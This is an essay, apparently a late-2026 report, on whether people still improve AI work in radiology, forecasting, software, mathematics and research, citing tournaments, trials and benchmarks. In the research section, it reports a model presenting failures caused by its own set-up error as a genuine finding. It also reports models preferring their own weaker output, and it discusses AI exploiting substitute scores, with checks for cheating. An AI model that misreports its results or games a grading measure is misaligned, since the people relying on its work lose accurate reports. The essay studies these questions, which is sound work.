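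The law also keeps radiologists involved. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools American regulators have approved for clinical decisions mostly support a doctor rather than work autonomously. Developers expect doctors to check what the AI produces and take responsibility for it. Even in MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. This protection doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate than the AI, so it could last after they no longer are. But lawmakers, regulators and insurers can reverse it, and each trial in which an AI does well alone gives them more reason to reconsider.

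Demand is the third reason, and it varies with the kind of scan. After a 44% cut in reading, Sweden would have to screen about 79% more women to keep its radiologists reading as many mammograms as before. It already invites women aged 40 to 74 regularly, so it has few more to invite. Demand for other kinds of scan has more room to grow, particularly where patients are waiting for them. In a news release that AJMC quotes, MASAI lead author Jessie Gommers said AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times.

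Breast radiologists are in short supply, so for now the time AI saves goes to backlogged work. That will change if hospitals clear their backlogs while AI takes over more of the reading. By the count Mousa cites, an AI that read every image without help would free 36% of radiologists' time. Hospitals would then need about 56% more of everything else radiologists do to keep them all fully employed.

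## Do people improve machine forecasts?

People still improve some machine forecasts, mainly when they have specific information that the machine lacks. But on ordinary questions about world events, the best AI systems had become roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters by late 2026. Averaging human and machine forecasts can still be more accurate than using either alone, though the gain is usually small and sometimes zero.

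Forecasting is a good field for testing human-machine teams because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened, such as whether it rained. They don't need a panel of specialists to determine the right answers, as the chest X-ray experiment did.

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

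Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% on every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by doing the same. A single score is little evidence of skill, because events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten, so researchers average the scores over many questions.

### Weather and sales

Weather forecasters have worked from computer models for decades. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) compared the US National Weather Service forecasters' predictions with those of the models. Over about two decades, the forecasters' next-day forecasts of an inch or more of rain were 20% to 40% better than those of the two main American models and 5% to 15% better than those of the leading European model.

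The forecasters improved most on the raw computer models when predicting extreme rain a day or so ahead. They also improved temperature forecasts a lot when they changed the computer's figure by at least 8°F. But they did not beat the best automatic method, which combined many model runs and corrected for known local errors. The study predates AI weather models, which have changed the comparison again.

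Planners who forecast sales have a similar record. In many companies, software predicts demand for each product and a planner then adjusts the figure. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of them.

Large adjustments tended to make forecasts more accurate, while small ones often made them worse. A planner who doubles a forecast probably has information the software lacks, such as news of a promotion or a big new order, whereas a 3% increase may just be a reaction to last week's sales, which are already in the software's data. Downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction. This pattern looks like optimism, perhaps because sales staff have targets to meet.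 A company could therefore improve accuracy by forbidding small adjustments and asking for a reason for large ones.

More accurate forecasts can conflict with a company's other goals. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study in which AI support made demand forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but lowered total sales, possibly because a shop that orders exactly what it expects to sell runs out more often than one that orders too much.

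### Early tests on world events

Less data is available on wars, elections and epidemics than on rain or shampoo sales, so people might improve machine forecasts of them more. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested this in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began before language models were useful for forecasting. One entrant, SAGE, showed people forecasts from statistical models and then combined the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. Over eight months, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions.

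SAGE was more accurate than a comparison group of people with no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's predictions also did better than those who saw only historical data. Both results show that machines helped people, but they provide less evidence about whether people helped the machines. The statistical models of the time also couldn't use information from the news.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and Park (2024) gave 991 people a language model to consult while each answered six forecasting questions. One version of the model gave careful forecasting advice. They told another to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, which are how often similar events have happened before. A control group had a less powerful model that offered no specific forecasts.

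Both assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. The deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, perhaps because it was still a frontier model that could supply relevant facts and a definite number to start from, and perhaps because participants could ignore its more extreme advice. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

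The bad assistant may also have been less helpful than it looked. One of the six questions produced extreme results, and without it the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Schoenegger and Park made that comparison after seeing the data, and the result isn't very reliable because it changes so much when one question is removed. The gain over the control group is better established, but it is evidence of augmentation. The assistants also date from early 2024 and are now long out of date.

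### AI against the best human forecasters

The usual human standard in forecasting is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare people with AI. The system scored 0.108, and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. Several copies of a language model searched the news separately, and a supervising model then looked for evidence to settle their disagreements. Finally, a formula moved the forecasts further from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too cautious.

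In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the start-up Cassi was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions are a harder test of judgement than the benchmark's others, which ask about data series such as share prices and suit machines that can look up many past cases.

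Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems have answered newer questions since then, and the benchmark uses a statistical adjustment to compare scores on different questions. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute itself lists it as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

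Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Its human team has ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site, and its AI team has the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
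|---|---:|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | includes zero |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.3 means they gave it more than 99% as much.

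Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that the professionals' remaining lead could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The rules differed slightly, since the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes. Metaculus also found that the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

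The Metaculus professionals may have used AI themselves, since de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If so, the tournaments compared people who had AI help with AI that had no human help, which would make the results fairly direct evidence on whether people improve machine forecasts. The professionals' advantage shrank from about 20 points to almost nothing in a little over a year.

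De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind about both AI and judgement. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take them too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

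The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* takes the more traditional view that human judgement remains critical where a problem is complex and data are scarce. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, offer some support for this. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but researchers told him in November that they thought AI was still worse than superforecasters on conditional questions. They expected it to improve gradually, and a proper test was under way.

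### Editing a forecast and averaging two

The weather forecasters and sales planners saw the machine's forecast first, then decided how much to change it. The alternative is to average separate human and machine forecasts by formula, much as researchers combined diagnoses from doctors and models.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Park and Tetlock, 2024) also compared revising forecasts with averaging them, but had machines do the revising instead of people. Two language models revised their forecasts after receiving the median human forecast. This improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the original human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

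Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, measured how much less a second forecaster adds after seeing the first forecast. They used 4,974 questions that already had a forecast, usually from a prediction market or a crowd. When the language models answered without seeing that forecast, the best combination of their answers with it lowered the Brier score by 0.00153. When they saw it first, the gain was 0.00072, less than half as much. Someone who has seen a forecast tends to move towards it, so their answer adds less new information.

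*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with a real-money prediction market. Most people either adopted the AI's answer or used the AI to confirm a guess they had already made. Those who adopted its answer matched the AI, while those who used it for confirmation did worse. A minority questioned the AI properly and matched or beat the market. Some people in any small sample will do well by luck, but the result suggests that an average across everyone who edits machine forecasts can hide a few who do it well.

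Editing also makes a crowd's forecasts more alike. If 100 people make independent mistakes, many of them cancel out in the average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that if all 100 consult the same AI, they may share its mistakes. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes, so the crowd's forecast could become less accurate even if each person's improved.

Still, averaging works badly when a person knows a decisive fact that the machine's forecast leaves out. Suppose the machine gives a merger a 90% chance, and a lawyer who has just learned that a regulator will block it gives it 2%. A plain average is 46%, which is far too high. Someone allowed to edit the machine's forecast could replace it instead. That is why large changes by weather forecasters and sales planners did so well, and it suggests a workable rule, which is to average by default and let people override the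 result only for a specific fact that they can write down.

### Why a weaker forecaster can help

Suppose a machine and a person forecast two events, and both events happen. The machine gives them 90% and 40%, and the person gives them 40% and 80%. The machine's average Brier score is 0.185 and the person's is 0.200, so the person is the weaker forecaster. Averaging their forecasts gives 65% and 60%, which score 0.141, better than either forecaster alone.

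The average scores best because each forecaster made a bad mistake where the other did well, and the Brier score penalizes one large error more than two moderate ones. If the person had instead said 80% and 30%, both forecasters would have been badly wrong about the second event. The person's score would be 0.265 and the average's 0.223, both worse than the machine's 0.185.

The average of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average. Alur and colleagues use this to explain why running the same AI ten times and averaging the results helps so much. But combining a weak forecaster with a strong one may not beat the strong one alone.

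A short formula gives the condition for that. Call the machine's Brier score M and the person's P. An error is a forecast minus the outcome, and C is the average of the machine's error multiplied by the person's error on the same question. If the person's forecast gets weight w and the machine's gets 1 − w, the combined forecast scores:

(1 − w)²M + w²P + 2w(1 − w)C

The weight that makes this as low as possible is:

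w = (M − C) ÷ (M + P − 2C)

The person's forecast should get some weight whenever C is smaller than M, even if P is larger than M. For example, if the machine scores 0.10, the person scores 0.12 and C is 0.09, the best weight for the person's forecast is 25%, which gives a combined score of 0.0975. An equal average would score 0.100, the same as the machine alone, so a poorly chosen weight can eliminate the gain from including the person's forecast.

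In this example, the benefit disappears when C rises to 0.10. That happens if the person's forecast is just the machine's forecast with random changes added, like a sales planner's small adjustments. As with complete overlap, the person then has no evidence beyond the machine's, so the best weight on the person's forecast is zero.

Tiwari and colleagues derive the same result in a slightly different form and demonstrate it in a case where the machine is the weaker forecaster. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two sources with weights based on past questions improved those forecasts by 3.4%. The models improved forecasts from thin markets and small crowds more than those from busy markets and large crowds, presumably because a large crowd's forecast already reflects most of the information a model could add. By the same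 reasoning, a person should improve the forecasts of a hastily built bot more than those of a bot that has spent half an hour reading.

People can improve a machine's forecasts even when their own are less accurate. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) used a task in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than people did. A formula that weighted answers by confidence was more accurate when it included people's answers as well as the models'.

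Combining human and machine forecasts doesn't help when both make the same mistake, however the two are weighted. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. AI then solved one. A forecast of 5% for an event that happens scores 0.90, and so does the average of two such forecasts.

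### How much weight people deserve

Most of the recent evidence on weights comes from prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The price is a hard-to-beat stand-in for human forecasts because it combines the views of many traders who lose money when they're wrong. Some of these traders probably use AI.

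Alur and colleagues worked out the best weights for combining their AI system's forecast with the market price on two sets of questions. *ForecastGym* (2026), a newer benchmark, combined the average forecast of four language models with the market price at two fixed weights.

| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Combined | Weight on the market |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alur and colleagues, busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 67% |
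| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench markets | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 14% |
| *ForecastGym*, equal weights | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 50% |
| *ForecastGym*, mostly market | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 80% |

Only the first row shows a combination that beat both the AI and the market. The AI was less accurate than the market there, but the best combination still gave it about a third of the weight. On the ForecastBench questions the AI was more accurate, and adding the market price made its forecasts slightly worse. That estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the market's weight runs from zero to 58%. In *ForecastGym* the market alone did best, and the formula above implies that giving the models any weight would have made the forecasts worse.

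Other researchers have also found the market price hard to improve. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, on ForecastBench. None reliably beat the market price on the market's own questions; Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a firm that develops forecasting systems, found that combining a language model's forecast with the market price raised the probability given to the actual outcome by only about 0.1%, compared with about 9% for superforecasters' forecasts.

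The second figure suggests that good human forecasters know things that even a heavily traded market's prices don't reflect. But it comes from a single round of questions in 2024, with 23 superforecasters. Most of the language models in the comparison also lacked the research tools of a specialised system, and those that had such tools did somewhat better.

A single expert's forecast usually deserves less weight than a market's. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and AI models predicted how new ventures would fare. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. Combining them with the best person's predictions lowered the correlation to 0.67, and adding more people or more models didn't help either. Giving the person less weight might have avoided the loss, but the organisers would have needed earlier results to choose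 the weight.

Including weak machines also makes an average forecast less accurate. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against them. Averaging is therefore risky when nobody knows which forecasters are good.

The Metaculus tournaments could provide a much better estimate of how much people add to machine forecasts. In the spring, the professionals and the bots forecast the same 99 questions without seeing each other's answers, as a fair test of averaging requires, and the two teams were about equally accurate. By the formula above, two equally good forecasters should each get half the weight, and their average beats both unless they make exactly the same errors. So if any combination of people and AI still outperforms the best AI on questions like these, the average of a professional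 team and a bot team is a likely candidate.

Whether the gain would justify the cost depends on who wants the forecast. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A central bank setting interest rates might pay that to improve a Brier score from 0.100 to 0.095, but most people who want a forecast would not. Many of them had no forecast before AI made forecasts cheap.

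## What do people still add in software, mathematics and research?

When people use AI to write software, prove theorems or run experiments, they mostly choose the problem, steer the AI and check its work. AI does a growing share of the rest, and other software has taken over some of the checking. People still take part in most of this work, but hardly anyone has measured whether the results would be worse without them.

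AI is unusually strong in these fields, partly because it can often check quickly whether an answer works. A software test can run in seconds, and a program can check a formal proof line by line, whereas a forecaster may wait months to learn whether a forecast was right.

### Experienced programmers with AI

The best-known trial of AI programming tools found that they slowed developers down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large, established projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

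The 16 developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. Domenic, one of the developers, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 40% longer. The tools therefore did not even augment the developers' work. Yet the developers thought AI had made them faster, so people's own reports of how much AI helps them are weak evidence.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. It also tested people who knew their code extremely well, so an assistant may have added little to what they already knew.

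METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, explains that the comparison required developers to work without AI, but they had come to rely on it so much that they refused. If AI halves the working time of five developers and makes no difference to five others, the average saving is 25%. If four of the five who benefit refuse to take part, the trial measures an average saving of only about 8%.

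METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal of how AI tools now affect productivity. Bowley therefore objects to posts that present an 18% speed-up as the follow-up's result. The refusals suggest that many developers now find the tools very useful, but METR's first trial shows why we shouldn't rely on their own estimates of how much the tools help.

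A developer who writes code faster doesn't necessarily deliver a product faster. Dubach points out that teams still have to decide what to build, then review and test it. He cites research by DORA, a programme that studies software teams, which linked AI use to more software delivery but also to more instability.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Developers in the METR trial did tasks themselves with some help from AI. By 2026, a developer could hand a whole project to AI and supervise. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such project. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a language called Zig. He then used Claude to translate it into Rust, which is designed to prevent many memory errors. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

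Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story. But the new version does work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found a pre-release version of Bun, along with the names of 563 Rust source files. He concludes that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices.

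Reading all the code would have meant getting through nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 a minute for eight hours, so Sumner must have relied mostly on automatic checks. Willison describes an elaborate process that included trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers try to find faults in the code. Sumner's role resembled that of the two amateurs on the ZackS chess team, who succeeded by directing their computers well.

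He also made the decision to rewrite Bun, because he was tired of worrying about crashes. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, didn't admire that decision. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he recalls that Sumner used to take on problems before he was equipped to solve them, which Kelley thinks is a good way to learn but led to mediocre engineering. Sumner doesn't blame Zig for the crashes, and says its other users don't have the same bugs. The translation was fast and successful, but that doesn't show whether it was the best way to fix the program.

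Translating a program also suits AI better than most programming does. The old program, which Sumner had started writing in 2021, already specified in full detail what the new one should do. Someone building a new product has to decide what it should do and has no finished version to compare it with.

### Steering at Google DeepMind

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has published figures on how often people intervene in more ordinary programming. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that by September 2026 AI completed 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes. Yet only 11.9% of merge requests (sets of changes submitted for adoption) went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote important parts themselves.

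The two figures show that counting who writes the code can be misleading. We might conclude from the 91.3% alone that programmers had almost nothing left to do.

But the 88.1% doesn't measure how much people improved the code. A developer who sends three messages out of habit puts a request in that group even if the AI would have done just as well after one. Some of these requests may contain code that people wrote without AI. On the other hand, a request can count as autonomous after two human instructions, and a person may have chosen the task. To find out how much the steering helps, DeepMind would have to compare the quality of similar changes made with and without it.

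Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and research as a whole had not accelerated significantly. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems.

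These statements are hard to reconcile fully, although the laboratory's work may have changed between them. AI can also help a great deal with one step of research while others, such as training a large model, take as long as before. The October report is better evidence about the overall pace because it assessed the whole process. Neither source compares AI working alone with AI and scientists working together.

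### When AI has the main idea

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, some researchers now credit AI with the part of the work that people used to consider most human. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using the least total length of links, such as the least cable that would join a group of towns. A linear-time algorithm takes about twice as long on a network twice as large. Researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices, but for decades nobody had found one that doesn't.

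Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. Licklider proposed the opposite division of labour in 1960, with people forming the hypotheses and computers doing the routine work.

*Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that the ideas behind two of its theorems came out of the researchers' discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. The researchers then verified the results and checked that they were original. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) also discloses AI use, and its authors took responsibility for verifying every algorithm and proof.

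Such statements are useful because researchers have little reason to play down their own contribution. But the statements describe how a result came about, and can't show what would have happened without the researchers, because nobody gave the same problem to the same model alone. In a discussion, a person may ask the question that leads the AI to the right idea, as some ChatBench workers seem to have done, or the AI might have found the idea anyway.

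### How a proof checker replaces a referee

All three of these papers give people the job of verifying. Software can now do a large part of that job too.

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. A referee has to fill them in and may miss an error. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, someone writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. Lean then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from what has already been proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author.

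*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cites the spanning-tree paper, acknowledges help from AI models, and comes with Lean files for its own results on finding the shortest routes through a network. Readers can check the proof by running the files instead of working through the argument.

Automatic checking also makes an unreliable AI far more useful. Suppose a model produces a correct proof once in 100 attempts. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read about 100 attempts to find one that works, which would rarely be worth the trouble. With a checker, the model can make 500 attempts, with a more than 99% chance that at least one is correct, and the computer discards the incorrect ones.

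In the earlier model of human-machine teams, a person helps by catching the machine's mistakes. If Lean accepts a proof, even an expert will find no mistakes in its steps. The human advantage in this task disappears as soon as someone puts the proof into Lean, whereas in chess it seems to have shrunk gradually.

People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right theorem. For example, a programmer who wants to prove that a navigation program is reliable might write the theorem "every route the program gives is the shortest one". A program that never gives a route satisfies this theorem. Lean would accept the proof, and a person would have to notice that the theorem doesn't require the program to give a route. This is much less work than checking a long proof, because a theorem and its definitions may take up a page while the proof takes up hundreds. AI may also learn to do this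 task, but no proof checker can determine whether the theorem says what the person meant.

A proof in Lean can also be nearly unreadable. Khanna, Putterman and Song simplified and clarified their result so that others could understand it, and mathematicians often value a proof for the ideas they can use elsewhere. These papers don't compare how well people and AI explain AI's proofs, either.

Choosing the problem is harder to automate in principle, but people have already identified the famous open problems. The Millennium Prize Problem that AI solved in 2026, for example, had been on a public list since 2000. People will contribute more by choosing problems if they can find good ones that aren't on any list.

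### Research taste

Researchers often name research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments, as something people will keep contributing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability by giving people and AI models eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the text on which to train a language model. The person or model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

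Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison. A model was twice as efficient as the expert if it reached in 20 hours a score that took the expert all 40 hours.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, the model would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

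Recent models have become much quicker at reaching a given result, but the quality of their final results has risen much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

Opus 4.8 wrote the experts' code, so they were already part of a human-AI team that divided the work, and a team made up only of AI beat them. But the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study didn't test an expert and Opus 5.5 planning experiments together. Such a team might have done better than either.

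Jaffe and Sherburn found that experts could add a check against chance results. The strongest experts first reran the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, so some of its apparent improvements could have been due to chance.

They found less support for the idea that people supply the originality. They found no major component that was new to the research literature in 540 of the models' submissions, or in the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard method and 8% modified one. Original ideas may need more than 40 hours of experiments, or may be rare for everyone.

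### Work without a score

Every TasteVal problem came with a reliable score, but Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the score from four of them, so that the models had to judge how well they were doing. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four problems, this fall could be due to chance. The experts never tried the problems without a score, so their efficiency might have fallen too. Still, the result suggests people help AI a great deal by defining a good measure of success before it starts.

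Huxiu argues that scientific breakthroughs have no ready-made test, and that AI graded on a substitute will learn to exploit it. TasteVal offers some reassurance, because a check of the best current models' submissions found no cheating. But Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the problems to make cheating difficult, which was a human contribution.

They also chose the problems, and TasteVal doesn't measure that part of research taste. Anthropic has tried to measure it with a benchmark called TASTE, in which an AI picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The 92 pairs were picked partly because experienced researchers agreed about them, but Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so when an AI disagrees with the experts, the benchmark can't show who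 is right.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its staff's work, including planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person.

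In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment on other AI models, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced human researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. Fable 5.1 made a similar error in TasteVal, where it also accepted a result without checking what else could have caused it.

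Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that a person still needs to choose between versions.

The finding that no model passed any task is weaker than it sounds, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. If evaluators drop each task that AI masters, AI will always fail most of the remaining ones. Epoch's daily work is more useful evidence. Epoch now partly automates those charts, while its staff still do the other tasks.

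The results of TasteVal and Epoch's test are compatible because the tests measure different parts of a researcher's job. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 beat experts when the problem and the score were fixed and another AI handled the code. Epoch's tasks also require someone to gather the context, infer an unwritten standard from examples and notice when something has gone wrong. Models are still weaker at these skills, although Fable 5.2's score suggests that they may be catching up quickly.

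### Is software in a centaur phase?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2026 that software had entered a centaur phase, like the one in chess, in which programmers with AI outperform AI alone, and that this phase might be short. In chess, teams of people and computers seem to have kept their lead over computers alone for roughly a decade.

The pace of change gives his prediction some support. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share has since reached 75%, with human developers reviewing it. But even if AI wrote all the code, people might still improve it by steering the AI. In chess, engines were already doing nearly all the calculation when centaurs were at their strongest.

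To show that software is in a centaur phase at all, someone would have to compare programmers with AI against AI alone. The studies of software and research don't make that comparison:

| Source | Person without AI | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, programming | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sumner, the Bun translation | No | Yes | No |
| Khanna, Putterman and Song, spanning trees | No | Yes | No |
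| Jaffe and Sherburn, experiments | No | Yes, but AI only wrote the code | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues, office research | Employee standard | No | Yes |

TasteVal comes closest to testing the kind of partnership Amodei has in mind, and the AI won. But its experts could use AI only as a programmer, which is much more limited than what he describes.

Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task once AI meets the human standard for it, as Epoch did with its charts. If so, the centaur phase in software will end at different times for different tasks. It may already be over for translating a well-tested program between programming languages, where a supervisor can't read all the output, but it may last much longer for deciding what a new program should do.

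A company with as many code changes as Google could test whether developers improve an AI's code by steering it. It could pick 1,000 suitable changes, let developers steer the AI on a random half and let the AI finish the other half alone. Reviewers who didn't know which were which could rate them, and the company could count the faults that appeared over the next few months. It would also have to include the cost of the developers' time, since steering that prevents one minor fault a week may not be worth a salary. The company would need to repeat the test with each major new model, because instructions that improve one model's code may make the next model's worse.

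## Would general-purpose AI leave anything for people to complement?

Even if AI could do every kind of work better than people, employers would probably still have some use for human workers, because each hour a person works frees some AI for other work. But the pay could be very low. Economists who have studied such an economy disagree mostly about what would still be scarce and how soon it might arrive.

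### Nowhere left to move

In software and mathematics, people who hand their old tasks to AI still choose the problems and check the results. Displaced workers in earlier industries also found other work, because each machine took over only some tasks. Spinners could become weavers, and young women who might have been telephone operators could become typists. An AI that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would take over those other jobs too, leaving displaced workers with nowhere to move.

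Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts this objection in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any that people invent later. In a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, Anton Korinek argues that no economic law requires automation to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys, though most economists expect it to because it has done so for two centuries. He thinks technology created jobs because human labour was the bottleneck, and that it may stop doing so once machines can supply the labour.

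New job titles are weak evidence that workers will still be needed. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat a new job as a new combination of old elementary tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what the output should look like, writes an instruction, reads the result and decides whether to try again. People did all these things long before AI. A machine that had mastered the elementary tasks could do a new job as soon as someone thought of it, so the reinstatement effect would no longer help workers.

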